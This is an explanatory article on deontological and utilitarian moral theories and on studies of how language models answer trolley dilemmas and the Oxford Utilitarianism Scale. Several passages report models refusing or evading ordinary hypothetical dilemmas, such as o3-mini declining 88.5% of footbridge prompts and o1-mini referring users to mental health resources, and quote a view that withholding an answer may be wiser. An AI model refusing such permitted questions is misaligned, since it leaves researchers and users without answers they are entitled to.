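# Deontological and utilitarian tendencies in the moral judgments of language models

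## What deontological and utilitarian judgments are

Language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Psychologists and computer scientists have given these models moral dilemmas and questionnaires originally written for human volunteers, and many have then described a model as "deontological" or "utilitarian". In moral philosophy, these words refer to theories of what makes an act right or wrong, but in the experiments they usually refer only to the option a model picked.

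### Two families of moral theory

Consequentialism is the view that the rightness of an act depends only on its consequences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism* defines the best-known version, act consequentialism, as the view that an act is right if and only if it produces more good, after subtracting the bad, than anything else the agent could have done on that occasion. Suppose someone has promised to help a friend move house and would now rather stay in bed. For a consequentialist, the promise matters only because breaking it would have bad effects, such as leaving the friend stranded and upset. The definition doesn't specify what counts as good, and consequentialists disagree about that. Some say pleasure, some say satisfied desires, and others add knowledge, friendship or respect for rights.

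Utilitarianism is the form of consequentialism that identifies the good with welfare. Its classic proponents, Jeremy Bentham, John Stuart Mill and Henry Sidgwick, took welfare to be pleasure and the absence of pain. A utilitarian adds up the welfare of everyone an act affects and counts a benefit to one person as much as a similar benefit to another. An act that makes ninety people slightly happier but ruins ten lives may well lower the total, so the slogan "the greatest happiness for the greatest number" is slightly inaccurate. A utilitarian must be willing to harm a few people where that does the most good, and must give a stranger's welfare the same weight as their own. Psychologists measure these two attitudes separately. Utilitarianism also makes producing the best result a duty, so it is wrong to choose an act when an available alternative would have a better result.

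Deontology takes its name from the Greek word for duty. In its most familiar versions, a choice is right because it conforms to a moral norm, so some choices are forbidden however good their results. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* (2007) explains that such a norm binds a person even when breaking it once would prevent several other people from breaking it. For example, a person may not commit one murder to prevent two others. Deontologists do care about outcomes, but they hold that morality sometimes forbids the act with the best outcome and sometimes permits an act with a worse one, as when a parent saves their own child instead of two other children. They disagree about where the prohibitions come from. Some locate the wrong in intending harm, some in causing harm as opposed to allowing it, and others in using a person's body for other people's benefit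 without consent.

The two families conflict in a case that philosophers call Transplant. Five of a surgeon's patients will die unless each gets a new organ, and the surgeon could save them all by killing a sixth, healthy patient and transplanting that patient's organs. If the killing would have no further effects, so that nobody finds out or loses trust in hospitals, act consequentialism requires the surgeon to kill the healthy patient, while deontology forbids it. Almost everyone who hears the case thinks the killing would be wrong, and many consequentialists would like to agree. Some reach that conclusion by judging general rules by their results and then judging individual acts by those rules.

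### The switch and footbridge cases

Psychologists have mostly studied this disagreement with two stories about a runaway trolley, which the philosophers Philippa Foot and Judith Jarvis Thomson made famous. In the switch case, the trolley is about to kill five people, and a bystander can divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one person instead. In the footbridge case, the bystander is standing on a bridge over the track next to a large stranger. The only way to save the five is to push the stranger in front of the trolley, which will stop it but kill the stranger. Cases in which saving several people requires harming one are called sacrificial dilemmas.

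Someone who only counts lives will give the same answer in the switch and footbridge cases. But the psychologist Joshua Greene, in *The Secret Joke of Kant's Soul*, reports a consensus among philosophers and experimental subjects that diverting the trolley is acceptable and pushing the stranger is not. One explanation is that pushing the stranger uses a person to save the five, because the stranger's body stops the trolley. In the switch case, the five would survive even if the side track were empty. Another difference is that the footbridge case involves physical contact with the person who is killed.

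Thomson devised a third case that counts against the first explanation. In her loop case, the side track curves back to the main one, so the trolley would still reach the five if the one person's body did not stop it. The bystander again uses a person to stop the trolley, yet Greene reports that most people still accept diverting it.

*Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2020) reports the largest set of human answers, collected from 70,000 visitors to a website. Averaged over countries, 81% chose to sacrifice the one person in the switch case, 72% in the loop case and 51% in the footbridge case. That order held in every country. The majority against pushing did not appear, perhaps partly because the participants were volunteers on a viral website and, by the researchers' estimate, about a third were young, college-educated men.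 Willingness to sacrifice the one person also differed a good deal between countries, and was much lower in China and Japan than in the United States. The solid finding about humans is thus that more people accept the switch than the push. How many accept either one depends on whom researchers ask, so any claim that a model is "more utilitarian than humans" depends on which humans it is compared with.

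### Labels for verdicts

Psychologists often call an answer "characteristically" deontological or utilitarian. Greene introduced the adverb to sort judgments by their content. A judgment is characteristically consequentialist if the most basic consequentialist principles easily justify it and deontologists have to work hard to defend it. It is characteristically deontological if the reverse holds. Greene's example is Thomson, whose view that turning the trolley is fine counts as characteristically consequentialist even though she is a committed deontologist. Likewise, a consequentialist who condemns the surgeon in Transplant gives a characteristically deontological verdict. Gawronski and Ng (2024), in *Beyond Trolleyology*, write "utilitarian" where Greene writes "consequentialist", but sort answers the same way.

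A deontological judgment is a verdict that fits a duty or prohibition, such as refusing to push the stranger. A utilitarian judgment is a verdict that fits maximising total welfare, such as pushing the stranger. Both labels apply regardless of why the person or model gave the verdict.

This distinction matters because people can give the utilitarian verdict on a case without accepting what else utilitarianism implies. Sheskin and Baumard (2016), in *Switching Away from Utilitarianism*, put the switch case to 100 American volunteers online. In one group, 70% said it was acceptable to divert the trolley. In the other, only 36% said it was morally required, though utilitarianism requires it. A general reluctance to call anything required does not explain the low figure, since 92% of a further group said diverting the trolley was required when the side track was empty. In another experiment,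 the trolley threatened one person on either track. A utilitarian should be indifferent between the tracks and so find diverting the trolley acceptable, but only 28% of participants did.

Gawronski and Ng note that people with strong psychopathic traits are more willing than others to accept sacrificing someone to help others. This is probably because they mind less about hurting someone, rather than because they care more about everyone's welfare. A test with two options can't distinguish these attitudes because both lead to the same answer.

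Quinlan and Cohen (2025), in *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence*, set out what a researcher would have to assume to infer people's reasoning from their choices. People would have to use only utilitarian or deontological reasoning, each kind would always have to lead to its own option, and nobody could make a mistake in applying it. If half the answers favour pulling the lever, half the respondents may have reasoned as utilitarians, or everyone may have been guessing.

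Greene's dual-process theory holds that quick, automatic emotional reactions tend to produce deontological judgments, while slower, more effortful deliberation tends to produce utilitarian ones. On this account, the thought of pushing a man to his death provokes a strong emotional reaction, while the thought of throwing a switch leaves people calm enough to compare the number of lives at stake. Researchers who study language models have borrowed the idea to ask whether a model becomes more utilitarian when it reasons before it answers.

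The claim they rely on has rather weak support in humans. Rehren (2024), in *The effect of cognitive load, ego depletion, induction and time restriction*, pooled 68 studies with about 14,000 participants, in which experimenters hurried people, distracted them, tired them out or told them to think carefully. The pooled effect was in the direction Greene predicted, but it was only 0.06 standard deviations and fell just short of statistical significance. A standard correction for unpublished studies reduced it to roughly zero.

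### How a language model comes to answer a dilemma

Language models acquire their moral sense in stages, without anyone writing moral rules into them. *Procedural Dilemma Generation for Evaluating Moral Reasoning in Humans and Language Models* (Fränken, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) describes them as acquiring it implicitly, through training data and optimisation.

Developers first produce a base model by training it on an enormous body of text to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. Given the footbridge case, a base model continues the text plausibly, perhaps with an answer, but equally with a second dilemma or the next paragraph of a philosophy handout. Any leanings it shows come from how people write about such cases.

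The next stage is instruction tuning, in which developers train the model further on requests paired with good responses, until it reliably responds to questions by trying to answer them. Then they usually add preference tuning, in which people (or other models) compare two answers to the same request and pick the better one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a second model to predict these preferences and then adjust the language model so that its answers score well. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) leaves out the second model and adjusts the language model directly on the comparisons. Both methods make the preferred kinds of answer more likely. If the people making the comparisons prefer cautious answers, the model will learn to be cautious, probably in its answers to trolley problems too.

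A model given this further training to act as an assistant is called an instruction-tuned model, and nearly every chatbot is one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that since January 2025, capability gains have come increasingly from training after the initial stage and from extra computation when the model is used. A moral tendency measured in a 2023 model may therefore be a poor guide to its successors, even if both learned from much the same text.

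Some of that extra computation goes into reasoning. Developers train reasoning models, mostly by reinforcement learning, to think through a problem in writing before they answer. Ordinary models do something similar when prompted to think step by step. In *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?*, Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2025) used both kinds of model, and also prompted models to decide first and explain afterwards. Each token a model writes depends on the ones before it, so reasons can affect the decision only if they are written before it.

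### Percentages and forced choices

At each step the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software then picks one. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature 0 the software always picks the most likely token, while at 1.0 it picks tokens in proportion to the model's probabilities. The same model can therefore approve of the push in one run and condemn it in the next, even with the same prompt and settings, so researchers ask each question repeatedly and report a percentage. Fränken and colleagues asked GPT-4 each question 20 times and Claude-2 five times, using 2023 models at temperature 1.0. Samway and colleagues sampled most of their models five times on each of 640 dilemmas.

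These percentages measure how often a single model gives an answer, whereas percentages in human surveys measure how many people give it. When 51% of visitors to a website would push the stranger, the visitors disagree with each other, but a model that approves the push in 51% of samples is inconsistent in its own answers. An average over many dilemmas is even harder to interpret, because a model that always says yes to half of them and no to the rest gets the same score as a model that answers every dilemma at random. Small samples also add noise. The standard error of a share *p* estimated from *n* samples is √(*p*(1−*p*)/*n*), which for an evenly split model is about 22 percentage points with five samples and 5 points with a hundred. Five samples are therefore too few for a precise estimate on any one dilemma, though they can be enough for an average over hundreds.

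Researchers generally use a forced-choice prompt to get answers they can count. The prompt describes a situation, offers two options and tells the model to pick one in a fixed format. Samway and colleagues, for instance, described a self-driving car whose brakes fail and asked the model whom to save, with choices such as a boy or an elderly man. Some models refuse or endorse neither option, and both kinds of reply are non-answers. Samway and colleagues repeated the question until they had a valid choice, up to ten times, and most models needed fewer than two attempts on average.

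Forced choice makes it easy to compare models with each other and with people, but it loses some information. A model that declines several times before giving in is recorded the same way as one that chose at once. Forced choice also leaves no way to record the view that diverting the trolley is acceptable but not required. About a third of Sheskin and Baumard's volunteers seem to have held that view, judging by the gap between the study's two groups.

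## Whether models would sacrifice one person to save several

Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl (2025), in *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?*, compared two OpenAI models from 2024: GPT-4o, which answers at once, and o1-mini, a reasoning model. They put the switch case and the footbridge case to each model 1,000 times with default settings. For the switch case they wrote "You know the Trolley Problem. Should I pull the lever?" and told the model to answer only yes or no and give the number of people who would die. They used the number to check that the model had understood the case.

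o1-mini endorsed pulling the lever in 99.2% of its replies, GPT-4o in 41.5%. On the footbridge, o1-mini endorsed pushing the stranger in 40.1% of replies, while GPT-4o never did. Pfeffer and colleagues called this clear evidence of a shift in ethical stance and wrote of a "utilitarian turn" in AI. They wondered whether models that are better at logic are more receptive to adding up lives than to respecting rights, because rights are harder to turn into a calculation. The idea resembles Greene's claim that deliberation makes people more utilitarian. They also acknowledged that they had tried only one prompt per dilemma and only one company's models.

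ChatGPT's answers to such questions had varied from the start. Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023), in *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment*, asked it on 14 December 2022, two weeks after its release, whether it would be right to sacrifice one person to save five. They started a new conversation each time and varied the wording slightly. ChatGPT sometimes argued for the sacrifice and sometimes against it. o1-mini's nearly unanimous answers were therefore a change from the mixed answers of both GPT-4o and the early ChatGPT.

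### Replies that are neither yes nor no

GPT-4o endorsed pulling the lever in 41.5% of replies and rejected it in 30.7%. The remaining 27.8% were non-answers, mostly remarks about how complex such choices are. In the footbridge dilemma, o1-mini evaded the question in 7.4% of replies and refused outright in 33.1%, which Pfeffer and colleagues attribute to restrictions on violent content. In 28 replies, it treated the dilemma as a real crisis and referred the user to mental health resources.

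Reporting only the percentage of "yes" answers in effect counts all these replies as "no". o1-mini endorses the push in 40% of all its replies, but in 60% of those that aren't refusals.

Deciding what counts as an answer also takes some judgment. *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in LLaMA 3.1-8B-Instruct* (2026) gives codings for 31 free-form replies to trolley cases from a small open model. In one borderline reply, the model wrote that diverting the trolley would be justifiable "from a utilitarian perspective" but never made a choice, so the reply counted as no choice. The model still reported a confidence of 8, the same as in a reply where it chose to divert the trolley.

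In *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, Himmelreich (2026) repeated the comparison on 5 March 2026 with the same GPT-4o version and prompts, again making 1,000 requests per model and dilemma. OpenAI had retired o1-mini, so Himmelreich used its closest successor, o3-mini, and added another reasoning model, o3, and a small non-reasoning model, GPT-4o-mini. The gap on the switch case reappeared. GPT-4o endorsed pulling the lever in 30.3% of replies and o3-mini in all of them.

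This time 49% of GPT-4o's replies were non-answers and 20.7% were "no". Non-answers thus made up about 49 points of the 70-point gap between the two models, compared with roughly half of a 58-point gap in the original study. When GPT-4o did answer, it favoured pulling the lever almost equally often in both studies (57% and 59%). GPT-4o is therefore not a deontological model, since it leans slightly towards the utilitarian verdict and often declines to give one.

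On the footbridge dilemma, the reasoning models now mostly refused to answer. o3-mini endorsed the push in 3.4% of replies and refused to answer in 88.5%, so comparing only its "yes" rate with that of its predecessor, o1-mini, would make OpenAI's small reasoning models appear to have become far less utilitarian.

### Four versions of the question

On 14 March 2026 Himmelreich tested the four models again with four versions of each dilemma, 100 times each. The first was the original prompt, which only named the dilemma. The second reversed the order of the answer words to "No or Yes". The third, the described version, gave the full story before asking "Should I pull the lever?". The fourth, the permissibility version, only named the dilemma and asked whether the act was morally permissible. The table gives the percentage of replies that endorsed sacrificing the one person, with the percentage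 of non-answers in brackets.

| Case and model | Original | Reversed | Described | Permissibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch, GPT-4o | 14 (69) | 14 (72) | 100 (0) | 99 (0) |
| Switch, GPT-4o-mini | 100 (0) | 88 (0) | 100 (0) | 100 (0) |
| Switch, o3-mini | 100 (0) | 100 (0) | 100 (0) | 100 (0) |
| Switch, o3 | 86 (14) | 94 (6) | 94 (6) | 97 (2) |
| Footbridge, GPT-4o | 0 (3) | 0 (0) | 0 (0) | 0 (0) |
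| Footbridge, GPT-4o-mini | 7 (0) | 0 (0) | 0 (0) | 92 (0) |
| Footbridge, o3-mini | 2 (86) | 2 (52) | 71 (0) | 53 (0) |
| Footbridge, o3 | 5 (55) | 6 (28) | 43 (30) | 9 (3) |

On the switch case, GPT-4o went from 14% to 100% when Himmelreich described the case, and to 99% when the question asked about permissibility. All four models were at 94% or above on both versions. The difference between reasoning and non-reasoning models therefore depended on how Himmelreich asked the question.

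Himmelreich attributes GPT-4o's low rate on the original prompt to safety refusals, set off by a user who seems to be asking for advice about killing someone. That probably explains part of the low rate but can't explain all of it, because the described version also contains the words "Should I pull the lever?", and GPT-4o answered yes all 100 times. The original prompt's request for the number of deaths may also have lowered the rate, since the described and permissibility versions both dropped it.

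Removing the non-answers doesn't always reveal a utilitarian verdict either. When Himmelreich named the problem without describing it and asked "Should you pull the lever?", only 3% of GPT-4o's replies were non-answers, but 59% were "no". Those "no" replies are hard to explain. The word "should" isn't enough to produce them, since the version that describes the problem also uses it. The missing description isn't enough either, since the version that asks about permissibility also lacks one.

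Sheskin and Baumard's volunteers were also far more willing to call diverting the trolley acceptable than to call it required, and a deontologist can call it acceptable too. GPT-4o's 99% on the permissibility question is therefore weak evidence of a distinctively utilitarian tendency. Its 100% on the described version is somewhat stronger evidence, because there the model said that the user should divert the trolley.

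In the footbridge dilemma, GPT-4o did not endorse the push in any version, and at least 97% of its replies to each version were a plain "no". o3-mini's endorsement rate ranged from 2% to 71% across versions, and the lowest rates came mostly from refusals. On the described version, o3-mini favoured pushing by more than two to one.

o3's answers don't even fit together. It told the user to push in 43% of replies to the described version but called pushing permissible in only 9% of replies to the permissibility version. If someone should do a thing, then it must at least be permissible. The two prompts also differ in whether they tell the story, which may account for the discrepancy, but then o3's verdict depends on whether someone spells out a dilemma that it already knows by name.

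Himmelreich concludes that the footbridge finding is partly confirmed, since reasoning models endorse the push more often than non-reasoning ones. GPT-4o-mini is an exception, endorsing it 92% of the time on the permissibility version. Its answers may be unreliable, though, because on the switch case it mostly answered "yes" even after Himmelreich swapped the meanings of "yes" and "no". Himmelreich cites its near-unanimous support for pulling the lever as evidence that a model doesn't need reasoning to give utilitarian answers. GPT-4o's rates of 99% and 100% are more reliable evidence for this.

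### The same prompt nine days later

Himmelreich gave GPT-4o the original prompt in both rounds of testing. It endorsed pulling the lever in 30.3% of 1,000 replies on 5 March but in 14% of 100 replies on 14 March, with the same prompt, settings and model version. The difference is more than four standard errors, far too large for chance. Within the first session, the rate stayed between 30.0% and 30.4% in each successive block of 250 requests.

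Most of the change was again in the non-answers, which rose from 49% to 69%, while "no" fell from 21% to 17%. Only 31 of the 100 later replies were a clear yes or no, and 14 of those were "yes", which is too few to tell whether the model's leaning had also changed. Himmelreich suspects that OpenAI had changed its safety filters or some other part of the system around the model. OpenAI's interface returns a code that would have helped to check this, but Himmelreich didn't record it.

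The model's refusals to answer yes or no don't seem to reflect a moral stance, although Pfeffer and colleagues point out that withholding an answer may be a way of acknowledging that the case is hard, and such caution could be wiser than either verdict. If the model's view of the case explained its reluctance, that reluctance shouldn't have grown by 20 points in nine days or vanished when the user described the trolley.

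### Whether reasoning makes models more utilitarian

GPT-4o and o1-mini differ in more than reasoning, including size, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of reasoning. *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models*, published in May 2025, tested models on crashes in which a self-driving car must hit one group or another. o1-mini almost always spared the larger group, but the full-sized o1, also a reasoning model, behaved much like GPT-4o. The study suggests that model size matters. If so, the result Pfeffer and colleagues found may be peculiar to a small model.

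A better test is to switch reasoning on and off in the same model. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (Madur, 2026) reports such a test, run in spring 2026 on Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3.5-397B. Madur wrote 100 moral scenarios, including 15 trolley problems or similar dilemmas, and asked each model about each scenario three times with reasoning and three times without. Reasoning changed the majority verdict on 1% of scenarios for Claude and Gemini, 6% for GPT-5.5, 8% for DeepSeek and 9% for Qwen.

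These numbers make it unlikely that turning on reasoning generally makes a given model more utilitarian, though the test was weaker for some models than for others. Claude's reasoning averaged 33 tokens per question, a sentence or two, while Qwen's averaged 2,639. Gemini's reasoning could be minimized but not switched off. But even Qwen, which reasoned at by far the greatest length, gave the same verdict with and without reasoning in more than 90% of scenarios.

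In Madur's results, five models from 2026, answering without reasoning, all called it permissible to pull the lever in the switch case, but only Gemini called it permissible to push the stranger. GPT-5.5 and Claude also rejected the sacrifice in Thomson's loop case, where the one person's body stops the trolley. The other three accepted it, as most people do. These results suggest that GPT-5.5 and Claude object more consistently than most people to using someone's body to save others, though three samples per case is very few.

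The training data for all these models almost certainly included the trolley cases, from textbooks, blogs and earlier studies. Madur therefore warns that when the models all agree on a case, they may just be repeating the answer most philosophers give. The same worry applies to the footbridge case, because the usual reason for refusing is also well known.

### Harm as a means and harm at close quarters

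Researchers can avoid this problem by using stories that no model was trained on. Fränken and colleagues published a set in April 2024 in which they varied whether a harm was a means to a good outcome or a side effect of it, and whether the harm would have happened anyway. In one story, an architect can improve a city park, but residents will temporarily lose a place they love. The researchers tested 100 people, GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 on ten scenarios, and used only mild harms because severe ones tend to mask other influences on judgment.

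People found an act less permissible when the harm was a means rather than a side effect, but the effect was small (0.09 on the study's measure, compared with 0.24 for whether the harm was avoidable). Both models' judgments shifted in the same directions. So the preference for side effects over means also appears outside trolley problems and in cases that models could not have memorised.

It is less clear that the models' judgments depended on the causal structure. The stories in which the harm was a means contained the words "as a means to", so the judgments could have depended on that phrase instead. GPT-4 also wrote the stories, and Fränken and colleagues had to generate the two kinds separately because it couldn't reliably distinguish means from side effects while writing.

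Psychologists also distinguish personal dilemmas, in which the agent harms someone directly, from impersonal ones, in which the harm is more remote. The standard examples are the footbridge for personal dilemmas and the switch for impersonal ones. In *A moral Turing test*, Garcia, Qian and Palminteri (2026) mainly studied whether people could tell a model's moral justifications from a human's. For material, they gave 60 scenarios previously used by Greene's group to 30 people and, 30 times each, to two old GPT-3.5 models, davinci-002 and davinci-003. Although the paper appeared in August 2026, it did not test current models.

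People and both models endorsed the utilitarian option more often in impersonal cases than in personal ones. Neither model was more utilitarian than the people, and in personal cases davinci-003 was less so. The difference between the two kinds of case was 0.69 standard deviations for people, 2.23 for davinci-002 and 12.11 for davinci-003. The last figure is so large partly because 30 runs of one model give nearly the same answers, which makes the standard deviation very small, whereas the 30 people differed from one another. Garcia and colleagues also discarded replies without a clear yes or no, 58 from the set with davinci-002 and 180 from the set with davinci-003, so their rates describe only the replies that gave a clear answer.

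### Verdicts that change with the scenario

Results are less clear-cut for scenarios involving hospitals, kidnappings and car crashes. Barabadi, Fotuhabadi and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning*, gave ChatGPT 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 12 scenarios that Iranian volunteers had answered in earlier studies. They typed the questions into the ordinary chat websites and recorded one answer to each. When a model declined to answer, they told it to pick one of the options, so some of the recorded answers came only after the model had declined.

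In a three-way trolley problem, both models chose to flip the switch rather than push the stranger or do nothing. When the only choices were to push the stranger off a footbridge or do nothing, both refused to push. But both were willing to take the user's son off a ventilator to save five other COVID-19 patients, as were about 55% of the volunteers. When removing the son would not save the other patients, both left him on the ventilator.

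The models also rated options from 1 (not at all moral) to 7 (very moral). ChatGPT gave a 1 to taking organs from a comatose patient to save five people, and Claude gave it a 2. For moving five injured people into intensive care at the cost of an elderly patient's life, ChatGPT gave a 4 and Claude a 5. Both options sacrifice one person to save five, so the ratings depended on something besides the number of lives. Barabadi and colleagues note that the models usually preferred indirect harm to both direct harm and inaction.

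The ventilator cases suggest that the available alternatives matter too. In a different question, the models could save five people either by taking a young man off a ventilator or by sharing the machine, which would lower his oxygen and also kill him. ChatGPT rated removing him a 2 and Claude a 4, and both rated sharing the machine one or two points higher. Both had accepted removing the son when the only alternative was to leave him on the ventilator. But that question asked for a yes or no instead of a rating, so it's hard to say how much of the difference was due to the extra option.

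Barabadi and colleagues conclude that the models alternate between deontological and utilitarian judgments depending on the scenario. Some of the judgments counted as deontological come from everyday questions that don't really separate the two views. Both models refused to keep the money in a lost wallet, to lie on a CV and to try to win a judge's favour over lunch. Duty supports these refusals, but a utilitarian would probably refuse as well, since one person gains at other people's expense. The medical cases are better evidence of alternation, because the models accepted some deaths and ruled out others when the number of lives saved was the same.

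Some answers also changed between model versions. ChatGPT 5 made the same choice as ChatGPT 4 in 82.4% of comparisons, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 matched Sonnet 3.5 in 70.6%. With so few questions and so little repetition, randomness could account for some of those changes.

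## Harming for the greater good and helping impartially

The footbridge and hospital cases test views on harming someone to save others, but not on how much a person owes to strangers, a question to which utilitarianism gives an equally unusual answer. *Beyond Sacrificial Harm* (Kahane, Everett and colleagues, 2017) argued that these are two separate parts of utilitarian thinking, and that psychologists had mostly studied the less important one, the willingness to harm. If that is right, a model's verdicts on trolley problems can't show how utilitarian it is overall.

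### Two departures from ordinary morality

Utilitarianism differs from ordinary morality in both the harm it allows and the help it demands. Kahane and colleagues define instrumental harm as the willingness to harm some people to bring about a greater good. They define impartial beneficence as the view that everyone's welfare counts equally and that one should help strangers even when this requires real sacrifice.

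Kahane and colleagues use British charity figures to show how demanding impartial beneficence is. The median donation was £168 a year. Many members of the effective altruism movement pledge to give a tenth of their salary, which would be about £2,700 a year for someone on the median salary. Even that is arguably well below what strict utilitarianism requires.

Someone can accept either part without the other. An egoist may see nothing wrong with killing in itself but not care about the greater good. A generous person may give most of their income to distant strangers but think killing an innocent person is never acceptable. Trolley cases can't be used to distinguish the egoist from the utilitarian, because the bystander gives up nothing and everyone on the tracks is a stranger. They also cover only one kind of moral rule. Kahane and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people who accepted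 sacrificing one person were no more willing than others to approve of lying for the greater good.

Their best illustration compares two imaginary people. One is a psychopath who cares only about himself and would push the stranger without hesitation. The other is a vegetarian who has donated a kidney to a stranger and gives most of her money to charities in poor countries, but who recoils from violently killing one person to save five. Under the usual scoring of dilemmas, the psychopath has a strong utilitarian bias and the altruist a strong deontological one, even though the altruist is arguably much closer to a utilitarian.

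### The Oxford Utilitarianism Scale

Kahane and colleagues developed a questionnaire, the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale, to measure the two attitudes separately. They collected 94 statements and had 11 moral philosophers review them, including the utilitarian Peter Singer. Then 960 people rated the 77 statements that remained. The researchers looked for groups of statements that people tended to accept or reject together, and kept nine statements in two groups. Respondents rate each one from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), where 4 means they neither agree nor disagree.

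Five statements measure impartial beneficence. One holds that it is wrong to keep money one doesn't need when effective charities could do a lot of good with it. The others concern giving up a leg to save a life, donating a kidney, caring about all human beings equally, and whether failing to help is as bad as doing harm. The other four statements measure instrumental harm. One holds that torturing an innocent person is permissible if that is the only way to find a bomb that would kill hundreds. The rest concern harming one innocent person to help several, brief political oppression for the sake of general happiness, and accepting innocent deaths as collateral damage.

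A second group of 282 people averaged 3.65 for impartial beneficence and 3.31 for instrumental harm, leaning slightly against both. *Moral responses to the COVID-19 crisis* (Navajas et al., 2021) used the scale with 15,420 people in ten Latin American countries and found similar averages, 3.88 and 3.38.

Scores on instrumental harm and impartial beneficence were almost unrelated in the group of 282, with a correlation of 0.14. People with more psychopathic traits scored higher on instrumental harm but not on impartial beneficence. People with more concern for others scored higher on impartial beneficence and lower on instrumental harm. Those who scored high on impartial beneficence also said they would give more of a $100 bonus to charity, while scores on instrumental harm were unrelated to the amount.

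An experiment also supports the separation. In *Priming intuition disfavors instrumental harm but not impartial beneficence*, Capraro, Everett and Earp (2019) told some people to rely on emotion or intuition when answering the scale and others to rely on reason. In the first of their three studies, scores for instrumental harm averaged 3.54 with emotion and 4.27 with reason, while scores for impartial beneficence hardly differed (4.14 and 4.02). Rehren's pooled results leave it in doubt whether deliberation makes people more utilitarian, but if it does, it may affect only their attitude to instrumental harm.

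The separation isn't complete. People who scored higher on impartial beneficence were also somewhat more willing to accept the sacrifice in three dilemmas like the footbridge case, which Kahane and colleagues found puzzling. Among 81 graduate students and academics in moral philosophy, the correlation between the two scores was 0.75. Studying ethical theory may lead people to connect the two attitudes, or moral philosophy may attract people who already have both or neither. Language models learn from philosophers' writing as well as everyone else's, so it isn't obvious in advance which pattern to expect from them.

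The scale also has limits that matter more for models than for people. Three of the five statements about impartial beneficence concern self-sacrifice, and only one concerns favouring people close to you. A person who agrees that it is wrong to keep spare money is usually criticising their own conduct, but a language model has no money, kidneys or family, so it can agree without criticising its own. Its score is better understood as a measure of its view of what humans owe each other.

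### An early test on Delphi

Fraser, Kiritchenko and Balkır (2022), in *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?*, gave an adapted version of the scale to Delphi, a model that the Allen Institute for AI released in October 2021. Its developers had trained it on 1.7 million examples of people's moral judgments. Delphi labelled acts as good, bad or a matter of discretion and couldn't rate statements from 1 to 7, so the researchers turned each statement into two acts, such as sacrificing one's leg to save a life and choosing not to.

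Delphi got a perfect score for agreeing with impartial beneficence and did not agree with any act of instrumental harm. Its judgments of the opposite acts were less definite. For instance, it judged it wrong to torture an innocent person to stop a bomb, but did not judge it right to refuse.

Fraser and colleagues therefore predicted that Delphi would refuse to divert the trolley in the switch case. It said that doing so was "ok", though it rejected the push in the footbridge case and the sacrifice in eight other dilemmas. The researchers treat the switch verdict as an inconsistency, but it may not be one. Three of the four harm statements on the original scale concern harm as a means to an end, whereas the death in the switch case is a side effect. The fourth concerns side effects, but it says that such deaths are sometimes morally *necessary*, and someone can reject that while thinking it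 acceptable to divert the trolley. Many of Sheskin and Baumard's volunteers seem to have thought that diverting it was acceptable but not necessary. We therefore can't infer a model's verdict on the switch case from a low score for instrumental harm.

Fraser and colleagues suggest that Delphi's scores reflect the people who labelled its training data, who seem to have been mostly young, educated and liberal Americans. In the human study, Democrats scored higher than Republicans on impartial beneficence and lower on instrumental harm. The explanation is plausible, but the researchers inferred the labellers' politics from general information about such workers. Delphi also judged 11 of 16 merely odd acts to be wrong, including putting ketchup on a Caesar salad, which makes its rejection of every harmful act weaker evidence that it follows a principle.

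### Fifteen models from 2023 and 2024

Marraffini, Cotton and colleagues (2024), in *The Greatest Good Benchmark*, gave the scale to 15 instruction-tuned models. They first found that GPT-3.5's ratings depended on how the instructions presented the answer options, so they averaged the results over six versions of the instructions. Two versions used only words, in opposite orders. The other four used numbers, and two of these used 7 for "strongly disagree" so that a bias toward high numbers would cancel out.

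Each model had to copy the statement, reason about it and then rate it. The researchers asked for ten replies to every combination of statement and instructions, at temperature 0.5, which came to 540 per model. They then used GPT-3.5 to convert each reply into a number.

The table gives each model's average, in order of impartial beneficence. A number followed by B is the model's size in billions of parameters, the values adjusted during training. Mixtral 8x7B combines several smaller networks and is larger than Mistral 7B. A dash marks a set of ratings that Marraffini and colleagues considered too variable to use.

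| Model | Impartial beneficence | Instrumental harm |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1.1 7B | 6.14 | 2.42 |
| Falcon 7B | 5.84 | – |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 5.82 | 1.65 |
| Mistral 7B | 5.58 | 3.22 |
| Llama 3 8B | 5.49 | – |
| Yi 6B | 5.37 | 3.72 |
| GPT-3.5 | 4.78 | 3.03 |
| Yi 34B | 4.63 | – |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 4.43 | 2.12 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 4.21 | 2.11 |
| Llama 3 70B | 4.01 | 2.02 |
| *Human participants* | 3.65 | 3.31 |
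| GPT-4 | 3.64 | 2.04 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 3.15 | 1.53 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 3.13 | 2.97 |
| Falcon 40B | – | – |

Marraffini and colleagues conclude that most models strongly reject instrumental harm and highly endorse impartial beneficence. The results support the first claim well. Of the 11 models with a usable score for instrumental harm, nine scored significantly below the human average, Mistral 7B was close to it, and only Yi 6B was above it.

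The models that strongly endorsed impartial beneficence were mainly small. All five models with 8 billion parameters or fewer scored at least 5.37, while only 16% of people scored 5 or more. The only other model above 5 was Gemini 1.0 Pro, whose size Google hasn't published. Mixtral's 4.21 is significantly above the human average but close to 4, which means "neither agree nor disagree". GPT-4 matched the human average almost exactly, and Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3 Opus were significantly below it.

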